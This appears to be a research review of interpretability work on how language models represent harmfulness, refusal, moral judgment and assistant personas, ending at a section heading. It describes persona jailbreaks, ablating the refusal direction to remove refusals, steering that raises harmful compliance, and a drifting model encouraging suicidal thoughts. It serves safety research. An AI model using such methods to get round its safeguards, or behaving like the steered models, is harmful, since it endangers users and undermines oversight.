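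Models can discuss whether a rule deserves obedience and still refuse to help someone break it. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 configurations of commercial and open-weight models for help in getting around rules. Some of the rules were fair. Others were defective because they were unjust, absurd, imposed without authority, or open to a good exception. The models helped with 24.6% of requests involving defective rules and 4.2% of those involving fair ones, so legitimacy made some difference. But more than half of their refusals in the defective cases discussed why the rule might not deserve obedience. The true share is probably lower, because a language model graded the answers and human reviewers found that it overcounted such discussion. These behavioural results also cannot show whether the discussion and the refusal use the same internal representation.

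### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for that separation in the activations of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. A chat template adds a few tokens after the user's instruction to mark where the reply begins. The models refused much less often without those tokens, which suggested that refusal forms there, after the model has read the whole instruction. The researchers therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the prompt.

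Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so comparing the two kinds of request cannot separate the effect of harmfulness from that of refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested the exceptions: harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They checked whether the activations for these exceptions were closer to the average for refused harmful requests or the average for answered harmless ones. At the last token of the instruction, the exceptions were closer to the average that matched their harmfulness, but at the end of the prompt they were closer to the one that matched the model's response.

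The researchers took a difference in means at each position, which gave them a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the two was about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, so another test was needed to show that they do different things. In that test, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

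| Request | No steering | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how the model judges the request, while the refusal direction only triggers refusal words. The table supports the first claim better than the second. "No" is the answer for a harmless request and also a typical refusal word, so the refusal direction could push the model toward "No" strongly enough to hide a change in its judgment. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would remove the ambiguity.

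Two other findings suggest that refusal can change while the harmfulness signal stays largely intact. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions barely affected that signal, and some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) weakened the refusal signal much more than the harmfulness one. In Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness signal correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. *HARC* (2026) also finds separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, and trains models to couple them more tightly.

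Models may represent different kinds of harm separately. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and racial hate, and obtained 55 directions. A model could therefore have many representations of particular harms that all contribute to refusal, without any general representation of what is forbidden.

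### Features upstream of refusal

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, worked backwards from the refusal direction to the features that produce it. They used Gemma 2 2B's chat model and asked which changes in an early layer would most increase the activation along the refusal direction r in a middle layer. The gradient answers this for each prompt token t:

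g_t = ∂(h_middle · r) / ∂h_early,t

Here h_middle is the activation at the last token of the prompt. The researchers then scored each SAE latent j by how closely its direction d_j matched the gradient, summed over the prompt:

score_j = Σ_t g_t · d_j

Making a high-scoring latent more active should push the model toward refusal. The researchers tried this on three requests that the model answered but that they thought were close to being refused: planning how to hug someone, testing a new bacterium in a laboratory, and getting a client to pay for a service. The highest-scoring latents for the hug concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination, while the lowest-scoring ones concerned friendly gestures, farewells and greetings. The highest-scoring latents for the bacterium included death and infectious disease, and those for the payment included scams and concealment.

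Several of the top latents made the model refuse when added to the prompt's activations, and the reasons it gave matched the latent. With the infectious-disease latent, it cited a potentially dangerous pathogen. Randomly chosen latents had a smaller effect on the refusal direction. One reader objected that a model may refuse first and invent a justification afterwards, so the text of the refusal is weak evidence of its cause. The gradient and steering results are the stronger evidence because they do not depend on that text.

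These latents represent specific dangers, and none represents wrongdoing in general. That fits a harm-based account, but the evidence comes from three hand-written prompts and an arbitrarily chosen early layer. More general features might form in later layers. As with other steering results, latents that can cause a refusal are not necessarily the ones that cause ordinary refusals.

### Moral content before and after post-training

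*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) directly tests whether refusal depends on a model's representation of morality. Most of the work uses OLMo-3-7B because its developer, Ai2, has released checkpoints from throughout its training. Reblitz-Richardson first identified a moral subspace, meaning all the combinations of a few directions that track moral content. Taking the difference in means between morally loaded and neutral texts in three datasets gave three directions. One pair of texts contrasts a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist with a driver who waits behind a cyclist at a traffic light.

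This subspace formed early in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Its cosine with the fully pretrained version was 0.869 after 1,000 steps and 0.999 by the end. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, to a cosine of 0.757, and later stages hardly changed it.

The refusal direction changed much more. Its cosine with the pretrained model's direction for the same harmful and harmless requests was only 0.155. For 95% of random directions, the cosine was below 0.070, so pretraining did leave a weak precursor. But the precursor did not move closer to the final refusal direction late in pretraining, where the cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 checkpoints.

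Comparing 0.999 with 0.155 exaggerates the contrast, because 0.999 was measured between two points in pretraining and 0.155 was measured across post-training. The refusal precursor also stabilized during pretraining, as its cosine with its own final state rose from 0.93 to 1.0. It is fairer to compare 0.757 with 0.155, although these two figures come from different token positions. The moral directions are averaged over the tokens of a text, while the refusal direction comes from a template token that may have meant little to the pretrained model. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that post-training built most of the refusal direction and kept much of the moral subspace.

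Harm seems to fall in between. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* (Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi) steered the finished chat model with harmfulness directions from earlier checkpoints. Directions from late pretraining had modest effects of the expected sign, and those from post-training worked much better.

The moral subspace separates texts that raise a moral issue from texts that do not, so it groups kind acts with cruel ones. To get closer to the distinction between right and wrong, Reblitz-Richardson computed a moral-judgment direction from activations just before the model approved or disapproved of something.

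### Why comparisons fail at the decision token

The refusal and judgment directions both come from the decision token, the template token where the model is about to begin its reply. In OLMo-3-7B their cosine was 0.10. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, that would be about six times the chance level of 0.016. But activations at this token vary along far fewer dimensions than that. The participation ratio measures how many:

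PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where λ_i is the variance along the i-th independent axis. If the variance is spread equally over n axes and is zero on the rest, PR equals n. At the decision token it was 14.7 in OLMo-3-7B, 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. At tokens within the text it was above 30 in the first three models.

In a space of 14.7 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine of 1/√14.7, or 0.26, and would land within 0.10 of zero roughly a third of the time. The cosine of 0.10 between refusal and judgment is therefore unremarkable. Reblitz-Richardson interprets it as active separation because it is below the random level, but failing to detect a link is weaker evidence than that. The cosines for Llama (0.08) and Qwen (0.32) were also below their thresholds for random directions, and the Qwen result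 depended on how the analysis rescaled the activations.

Measuring how much of a direction lies inside the moral subspace is even less reliable at this token. A random direction would have about √(3/14.7), or 0.45, of its length inside a three-dimensional subspace. When Reblitz-Richardson held out each known moral direction and projected it onto the others, the result was 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). Since the test does not distinguish known moral directions from random ones, it cannot show that refusal lacks moral content. The same caution applies to the paper's finding that only 0.10 to 0.14 of the refusal direction's length lies in the moral subspace, since that direction comes from the decision token.

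### The interchange test

Since geometry could not settle the matter, Reblitz-Richardson turned to a form of activation patching in OLMo-3-7B:

1. Write pairs of requests with similar wording, one harmful and one harmless. One pair, for example, asks for a plan to embezzle an employer's funds and for a plan to handle them honestly.
2. Run the model on both. In one run, replace the content that feeds the decision token with the content from the other run.
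3. Measure how far this moves the activation along the refusal direction and along the judgment direction. These are the full effects.
4. Repeat the swap, but exchange only the part that lies in the top k dimensions of moral content, and divide the new effect by the full one.

A score of 1 would mean that those k dimensions carried the whole effect. With 42 pairs for refusal, the scores were:

| Moral dimensions exchanged (k) | Effect on judgment | Effect on refusal |
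|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Swapping random dimensions had almost no effect. As the swap covered more moral content, its effect on moral judgment kept growing, while its effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter of the full effect. Swapping a single harm direction produced 0.33 of the full effect on refusal, more than swapping all 16 moral dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on harm, while moral judgment depends on much wider moral content. When harm was removed from the moral subspace, the swap still had a small effect on refusal, at the limit of what the experiment could detect.

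These results leave a lot of room for doubt, however. If the harm direction carries a third of the effect, the experiment does not identify what carries the rest. It could be particular kinds of harm, the topic, or the words that differ between the two requests. The gap between judgment and refusal is also uncertain. Reblitz-Richardson's one confidence interval for it, computed on a related contrast, runs from −0.07 to 0.39, and resolving the gap would take an estimated 140 pairs. The gap also varies by layer. The table comes from layer 16, and the gap was much smaller at layer 12, where the scores were 0.53 for judgment and 0.43 for refusal.

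The outcome was also a shift in activations, which did not show that the swaps made OLMo refuse or comply. On a set of requests with gradually worse intentions, the model refused only about 17% of requests even at the worst level.

The refusal signal does not appear to come from a simple harm detector. The most important attention head accounted for 11.7% of the attention heads' specific contribution, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. None of the top ten heads mainly carried information about morality or harm.

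### Three other models

In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping moral dimensions at layer 12 accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment. The harm direction alone accounted for 0.59. Refusal therefore seems to depend on much of the same moral content as judgment. Representing harm with up to four dimensions did not explain this shared dependence, because those dimensions overlapped with the relevant moral dimensions about as much as dimensions for positive and negative sentiment did.

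The refusal decision also formed at an earlier layer in Llama than in OLMo. In Llama, removing harmful content reduced the refusal signal at layers 8 to 14 but had no clear effect at layer 16, although adding it there still increased the signal. In OLMo, removing it still reduced the signal at layer 16. An experiment that edits Llama's activations at too late a layer could therefore miss what the refusal depended on.

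The results for Qwen2.5-7B are inconclusive. Moral dimensions accounted for 0.54 of the effect on refusal, compared with 0.38 for the harm direction, so harm alone probably doesn't explain the effect. But the figure for judgment was only 0.12 higher than the figure for refusal, and with 19 pairs, the interval for that difference includes zero.

Reblitz-Richardson did not run the interchange test on GPT-OSS-20B. In the model's reasoning text, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with harm and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace, but this is only a correlation. Arguments inserted into the reasoning also changed the model's decisions. It refused 7 of 7 harmless requests when the inserted text argued that they were harmful, and complied with 6 of 10 harmful requests when the text argued that they were harmless. In a replication of the second test, it complied with 5 of 10.

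The models differ in size, training data and design, so we can't tell why Llama is the exception. Llama is the most relevant model to the question of shared mechanisms, because a broad moral representation is a more plausible common input to different kinds of rule adherence than a harm signal. But even the Llama experiments compared refusal with moral judgment and did not test whether the same content affects rules unrelated to morality.

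### Effects of ablation on judgment and persona framings

If refusal and moral judgment share a mechanism, ablating the refusal direction should damage both. Reblitz-Richardson tested this by removing the direction from the models' weights, then measuring refusal on harmful requests and accuracy on 48 forced-choice moral scenarios. A further test measured how often the models complied with borderline requests under four persona instructions. All figures are percentages before and after the edit.

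| Model | Refusal of harmful requests | Moral judgment accuracy | Compliance under persona framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5 → 0 | 75 → 79 | 75 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 → 0 | 87.5 → 81.2 | 90 → 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 → 47.5 | 75 → 60.4 | 70 → 95 |

The changes in judgment for OLMo and Qwen were within the range that random edits produced, but Llama's was outside it. Random edits of the same size left Llama's accuracy at about 74.7%, and ablating a persona direction left it at 75%. With the refusal edit at half strength, Llama's accuracy fell by 8.3 points while its refusal rate was still 90%, so the drop is not a consequence of refusing less. The drop fits the interchange result, since removing a refusal direction that contains moral content would also remove some of that content. The full drop amounts to seven answers across 48 scenarios, so it needs replication on a larger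 set.

The persona results are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than they appear. Before the edit, OLMo complied with borderline requests at different rates depending on its persona instructions, and afterwards these differences shrank toward zero. Personas may affect compliance through the refusal direction, but any differences between them would also disappear once a model complied with everything, whatever mechanism had produced them.

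A second ablation experiment on OLMo complicates the claim that refusal and judgment are separate. Reblitz-Richardson ablated directions from the activations at one layer, without changing the weights, while the model responded to 100 harmful requests. The refusal rate was 62% without ablation, and ablating five random directions changed no decisions. Ablating the judgment direction raised the rate to 74%, with twelve requests switching to refusal and none switching the other way. Ablating a persona direction changed one decision.

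So judgment had some influence on refusal, though in an unexpected direction, because ablating moral disapproval should have made refusals rarer if it caused them. The ablated direction may overlap with something close to the refusal mechanism, and the twelve requests may already have been borderline. Ablating the refusal direction in the same way did not eliminate refusal either. It switched 33 requests to refusal and 17 to compliance, and left moral judgment at about the same level as random edits did. The weight edit had removed refusal completely, so a side effect of one kind of ablation may not appear with another.

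### Harm or wording?

A rival view is that the refusal direction tracks the phrasing of a request, including its register, and only seems to track harm because harmful and harmless prompts are worded differently. The usual prompt sets make this plausible, because requests from safety benchmarks are often blunter than everyday ones. Refusals and answers also differ in register, since a refusal is usually a first-person statement and an answer is often a set of steps. A direction built from such text could reflect either difference.

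The harmfulness direction is especially vulnerable to confounding because researchers read it at the last token of the instruction, and instructions end in different ways. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the identity of that token explained the direction's readings in 71 of 75 training runs. Part of the apparent harm signal may therefore reflect punctuation or a common final word. Zhao and colleagues' exceptions are harder to explain this way, unless answered harmful requests happened to end like refused ones.

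Their finding at the end of the prompt is easier to reconcile with the idea that refusal responds to wording. Models often refuse harmless requests because of alarming words, and may answer harmful ones because they sound innocent. The grouping by what the model did could therefore partly reflect how the requests sounded.

Wording cannot fully explain the refusal decision, though. Lee, Breck and Arditi produced refusals without changing the text of their prompts, by strengthening latents for disease or fraud. The interchange test used requests with similar sentence structure, so a general difference between commands and descriptions would not explain its effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, dimensions for syntax and register captured at most 0.14 of the moral content that drove refusal, while a repeat estimate of that content from separate data captured 0.76.

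*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separates the refusal direction of Gemma-2-9B-IT into components for different categories and finds that steering can change the register of the model's refusals. This fits Joad and colleagues' evidence that different kinds of refusal have partly distinct directions, but the result concerns how the model refuses and leaves open what triggers the refusal.

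Testing whether refusal follows harm or phrasing would require requests that vary the two independently and all end in the same token. A blunt command and a polite question that ask for the same thing would make a better comparison than a command and a plain statement, because a statement about explosives asks for nothing the model could refuse. If refusal followed the phrasing, ablating the refusal direction should also remove the difference in how the model treats the harmless command and the harmless question.

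## How do models represent the persona they are playing?

A persona affects almost everything a model writes, whereas a refusal usually depends on a decision near the start of the answer. Researchers have found directions for individual character traits, and one, the Assistant Axis, that tracks how far a model has moved from its default character. Steering along this axis changes both how fully a model takes on an assigned role and how often it gives harmful answers, so the axis may link these two kinds of rule adherence. But the model also draws on the text that assigned the role as it writes each part of its answer, so the axis does not contain the whole persona.

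### Directions for character traits

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that the method needs only a trait's name and a short description, and a separate language model writes everything else. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method and lists what that model writes: five pairs of system prompts, 40 questions likely to bring out the trait, and a rubric for scoring answers from 0 to 100. In each pair, one prompt calls for the trait and the other discourages it. Half of the questions are used to extract the vector and half to test it.

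The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. The researchers average each answer's activations over its tokens. The persona vector is the difference between the mean of these averages for answers that show the trait and the mean for answers that suppress it. The researchers keep the vector from the layer where steering works best.

Because the vector comes from finished answers, it could reflect the flattering phrases in a sycophantic answer rather than whatever led the model to flatter. That is less likely given Chen and colleagues' finding that, before the model starts writing, the projection of the last prompt token onto the vector predicts how strongly the answer will show the trait.

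Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for seven traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Chen's team focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and also tested optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. Adding a trait's vector strengthened the trait, and subtracting the vector weakened it. A little steering toward evil made the model's advice slightly less ethical, and more steering made the model suggest manipulation.

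In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the effect of steering depended heavily on the layer. Steering Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a vector for carelessness raised its carelessness score from about 3 to 84.4 at layer 20, but the same strength gave only 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25. Editing a persona at the wrong layer could therefore make it seem unrelated to another behaviour.

Some traits also resist steering. At the same strength, the self-interest vector raised the model's self-interest score only from about 8 to 11, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training. Alternatively, the model may have rarely given selfish answers when asked to, in which case the vector would capture little of the trait.

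### Effects on traits that nobody targeted

Persona vectors are not fully independent. Beckmann and Butlin note that Chen and colleagues' vectors shifted together during fine-tuning. To test whether steering one trait changes another, Feng and colleagues held an "outgoing" vector at a fixed strength and varied a "compassionate" one. Over the full range, agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion rose only from 84.2 to 86.1. This is good evidence that these two traits are nearly separate, but other pairs may not be. For example, the vectors for nervousness and carelessness point in partly the same direction.

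Refusal can change much more than extraversion did. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three chat models on data that encouraged hallucination. They added the hallucination vector to the activations during training and removed it before testing. This is meant to stop a model from learning the trait, since the vector already supplies it. The table gives percentages for training without the vector and with it at the highest strength.

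| Model | Harmful answers on HarmBench, without vector | Harmful answers on HarmBench, with vector | Hallucination score, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |

Hallucination scores without the vector were between 89 and 100, so the technique reduced harmful answers far more than it reduced hallucination. General knowledge and coherence barely changed. Tang and colleagues suggest that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal.

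Another possible explanation is the fine-tuning data. Without the vector, Llama gave harmful answers to 61% of requests after training on the hallucination data, but to 8% after training on the sycophancy data. Training on the hallucination data had apparently damaged refusal, and the vector may mostly have prevented that damage. The hallucination vector may also include a general tendency to answer instead of declining, because the opposite of inventing an answer is often admitting ignorance. With the sycophancy vector, the changes were smaller and inconsistent across benchmarks. In Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench figure stayed at 48% while compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

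Dissimilar persona vectors can have similar effects, as dissimilar refusal directions do. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steers a Gemma and a Qwen model with vectors for critical roles such as a skeptic and a judge. Selected role vectors achieved 68% of the sycophancy reduction of a purpose-made vector in Gemma and 98% in Qwen, despite their low cosine similarity with that vector.

The effect of a direction can also depend on which persona is active. Beckmann and Butlin describe a direction that tracks how much the current persona favours a task. Under the default assistant, it is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. Under an evil persona, it is strongly active for phishing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports steering with a direction that amplifies the active persona. Under an evil persona, steering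 raised the average evilness grade from 3.14 to 4.9 and compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 95%. Under the default assistant, the evilness grade stayed at the bottom of the scale, but compliance was still 45%.

The paper concludes that the increase in compliance results from the change in persona. The 45% figure is hard to reconcile with that conclusion unless the assistant already complied about as often without steering. Either way, a direction's effect on the default assistant may not predict its effect during role-play well.

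### From 275 characters to one axis

Vectors for single traits do not show how a model represents whole characters. Lu and colleagues therefore compiled 275 roles, including gamer, editor, oracle and hive, with five system prompts for each. Under each prompt, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered 240 questions, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role from each model. For comparison, the researchers collected another 1,200 answers from each model with no system prompt or with one that told it to behave normally.

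A language model graded each answer as fully, somewhat, or not at all in the role. Lu and colleagues then averaged the middle-layer activations over the answers' tokens, keeping full and partial role-play separate and dropping any group with fewer than ten answers. This left 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first 4 components explained 70% of the variance among the role vectors in Gemma, while the same share took 8 components in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Beckmann and Butlin take this as evidence for a low-dimensional "persona space", but averaging over many answers removes much of the variation before the analysis. On ordinary chat responses, the persona components explained only 19.4 to 33.6% of the variance in activations.

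The first component was similar in all three models, and the roles' positions on it had correlations above 0.92 between every pair of models. Roles such as bard and ghost were at one end, and evaluator and consultant were at the other. The default assistant was only 3% of the way in from the edge of the range on this component, but at least 27% of the way in on the next nine. The second component was less consistent. It roughly separated collective characters from individual ones in Qwen and Llama, and informal characters from systematic ones in Gemma.

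Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis without relying on principal components, because the first component might mean something else in another model:

v = (average default activation) − (average of the fully role-played vectors)

The axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer of each model.

Part of the axis seems to predate chat training. Lu and colleagues used axes from chat models to steer the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. When the models completed phrases such as "My job is to", steering toward the assistant end produced more supportive and professional roles, such as therapist or consultant, and fewer religious ones. By contrast, post-training seems to have built most of the refusal direction, at least in OLMo-3-7B.

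### What steering along the axis changes

To test whether the axis affects role-play, Lu and colleagues chose 50 roles near its assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger. Models usually accept these roles while still describing themselves as AI. The researchers used four system prompts to assign each role and asked five questions about identity, such as "What is your name?"

Steering away from the assistant end made all three models more likely to drop their AI identity. When asked its name without steering, Qwen identified itself as Qwen, a language model, even though its system prompt had assigned it the role of a debugger. After steering, it identified itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Llama adopted new identities most often. Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities, while Qwen tended to invent human lives.

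Lu and colleagues describe this as greater willingness to embody a role, but the test mainly measured whether the model stopped speaking as the assistant. A model could do that without keeping to its assigned role. This seems to have happened under stronger steering, when the models often shifted to a mystical, theatrical style that had little to do with the system prompt. Moderate steering away from the assistant can therefore help a model adopt the persona it was assigned, but stronger steering can replace that persona with another.

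The second test used jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona. Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 pairs of system prompts and questions covering 44 categories of harm. The jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The rate for the same kinds of question without the persona was 0.5 to 4.5%.

Steering toward the assistant end significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers. Refusals rose slightly in some models, but most of the improvement came from models giving harmless answers. In one example, the system prompt made Llama an eco-extremist who promotes violence, and the user asked how to disrupt businesses that damage the environment. Llama normally suggested vandalism and cyberattacks, but with steering it suggested boycotts and reporting violations to regulators.

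Steering away from the assistant slightly raised the rate of harmful answers. The effect may have been small because the jailbreaks already succeeded often, and strong steering also made the text worse.

### When obeying a persona conflicts with staying harmless

The two tests suggest that moving a model along the Assistant Axis can strengthen one kind of rule adherence while weakening another. Steering a model away from the assistant makes it more willing to be the character in its system prompt, while steering it toward the assistant makes it less likely to cause harm, partly because it stops answering as the harmful character would. A developer who steers a model toward the assistant to make it safer may therefore also make it less likely to follow a legitimate instruction to play a character.

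This result is evidence against the axis measuring a general tendency to follow rules. If it did, steering in one direction should strengthen both persona adherence and harmlessness. The result fits better with the idea that the persona governs other behaviour. But because most of the safer answers were not refusals, the experiment is better evidence about how the model answers than about whether it refuses.

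The conflict also depends on which character the model is playing. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant on the axis, which measures distance from the default character, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. A model playing an angel could move well away from the assistant and still behave harmlessly.

No experiment measured both sides of the conflict on the same prompts. The role-play test used harmless professions and steered away from the assistant, while the clearest effect on jailbreaks came from steering toward it. A direct test would give models both harmless and harmful characters, steer toward the assistant, and score each answer for fidelity to the character and for harm. An equal drop in fidelity would suggest that steering weakens role-play in general, while a larger drop for harmful characters would suggest a more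 specific effect on those characters.

### Activation capping

Constant steering changes every activation, including those of a model that is already behaving as the assistant. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the activation falls too low on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the lowest position allowed. Despite the name, this sets a floor. Suppose v = (1, 0) and τ = 2. The activation h = (5, 3) has a projection of 5, so the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The activation h = (0.5, 3) has a projection of 0.5, so the minimum is −1.5, and subtracting −1.5v gives (2, 3). The correction moves the activation exactly to the floor and leaves everything perpendicular to the axis unchanged.

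The researchers tried different thresholds and ranges of layers in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The best settings applied the cap at every token, across 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. These settings cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, and the researchers report no loss of performance on four benchmarks. One of these, IFEval, uses 541 problems to test whether a model follows instructions about things such as length and format.

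This result leaves open whether following format instructions depends on the assistant persona. Capping only changes activations that fall below a floor, which Lu and colleagues set near the assistant's average position. IFEval problems are ordinary tasks that probably keep a model close to that position, so capping would change little whether or not the two behaviours share a mechanism. Steering the model away from the assistant and then running IFEval would be a better test.

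Lu and colleagues also chose the settings based on the jailbreak results and the summed change across the four benchmarks. Choosing the best of many settings tends to make results look better than they would on new prompts. A gain on one benchmark can also offset a loss on another, so the claim of no loss is stronger for the benchmarks as a group than for IFEval alone.

Capping is most likely to weaken obedience to instructions to adopt a persona, which IFEval does not test. The best evidence comes from a single conversation in which the user told Qwen to be a broker of inside information. With capping, Qwen still accepted the role but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. So a model may be able to keep part of an assigned persona while refusing to take part in the harm that comes with it.

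### Drift during conversations

A model can also leave its default persona without being told to. Lu and colleagues had three other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, and gave the model under study no system prompt. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like support and philosophical discussion of AI. The models mostly stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing, but moved away from it during the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. In one conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, the model recognised the distress and suggested that the user seek support from others.

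A model's position on the axis seems to depend more on the latest message than on the accumulated history, so "persona drift" may not be gradual. A numerical summary of each user message predicted 53 to 77% of the variance in the model's next position, but only 10% of the variance in how far it moved from its previous position. Requests for checklists or technical explanations brought models back toward the assistant. In the insider-trading conversation without capping, Qwen returned to its usual range after several how-to questions, then refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

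This may help explain why assigned personas faded and refusals increased in the long dialogues that Luz de Araujo and colleagues studied. If many of the later messages were ordinary requests, they could have shifted the model back toward its default character. The experiment did not measure activations, so this is a guess.

In a separate two-turn experiment, Lu and colleagues tested whether a model's position was related to harmful answers. In the first turn, Qwen3 32B answered one of ten harmless questions in one of the 275 roles, which gave 2,750 starting points. In the second, it was asked one of 440 harmful questions. The farther the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

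Position accounted for about 15 to 27% of the variance in harmful answers, based on the squares of those correlations. Activations near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, while those farther away sometimes did. Because system prompts set the roles, the correlations cannot separate the effect of position from that of the role's content. The capping results are better evidence that position itself matters, because capping leaves the prompt unchanged.

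### The axis in other languages

Lu and colleagues worked only in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the extraction in 31 languages with Qwen3-32B, using 30 roles and 50 questions. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Sampling noise explains little of the gap between Swahili and English. Two separate extractions had a similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili, and correcting for this noise would raise the Swahili figure only to about 0.41. Translation errors could explain more, since a language model translated the prompts and no person checked them.

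The differences matter for capping because the model's default activation in all 30 other languages fell below the threshold set for English. A cap meant to leave normal behaviour alone would therefore change it in those languages.

The effect on steering was smaller. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the assistant under a persona jailbreak, the axis from the conversation's language raised harmful assistance by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did.

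The Chinese axis was unusual because its similarity to the English axis was only 0.621, despite the large amount of Chinese text available for training. "Adherence" was among the words most closely associated with its assistant end. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant may be defined partly by rule-following, while the English one is defined more by helpfulness. That would directly link persona to rule adherence, but one word list is weak evidence.

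### How a persona combines with a task

A system prompt often assigns a persona and a task together, such as "As Warren Buffett, give advice". Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, studied how models combine them, using Gemma-2-2B-IT and Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. For each combination, Xu compared four prompts: a baseline, one that changed only the persona, one that changed only the task, and one that changed both. At a given layer and token, the separate effects are

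Δ_X = h(persona only) − h(baseline)

Δ_Y = h(task only) − h(baseline)

If the effects of X and Y add up, the activation for the full prompt should be close to h(baseline) + Δ_X + Δ_Y. Xu replaced the real activation with this prediction and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next ten tokens changed, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

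The prediction worked well in the early and middle layers around the start of the answer. Across 48 combinations of longer personas and tasks, the median divergence at Gemma's last prompt token was 0.072 at layer 10, 0.229 at layer 14 and 0.518 at layer 18. At layer 14, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of 0.818. The persona and task effects had a similarity of only 0.171 with each other, so persona and task seem to change this activation in mostly different ways.

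The low divergence in early layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because later layers can still read the persona from the prompt and could make up for a poor replacement. Xu's next experiment suggests that they do. Xu checked 24 longer answers per condition for words typical of the assigned persona, such as "scalability" for an engineer. These words appeared in 16 normal answers, 14 answers written with the additive prediction, and 15 answers written with the persona's effect at that token subtracted, but in only one answer when the persona was missing from the prompt.

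Xu also tried the reverse, removing the persona's text and adding its effect to the activation at the last prompt token. The median divergence from the normal answer fell only from 3.05 to 2.84. Inserting the real activation from the full prompt reduced it to 2.64, while adding the effect at several layers reduced it to 2.81 at best. Over a full answer, the model apparently keeps retrieving the persona from the earlier text through attention, so no single activation can replace that text.

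These are small models, and tasks such as writing a haiku are requests more than rules. Still, the result affects how to test whether personas and refusal share mechanisms. An edit at the last prompt token can change a refusal decision that forms there while leaving the persona almost intact. Steering and capping at every token avoid this problem, so they are better tests of whether a change in persona also changes refusal.

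## Does the persona control whether the model refuses?

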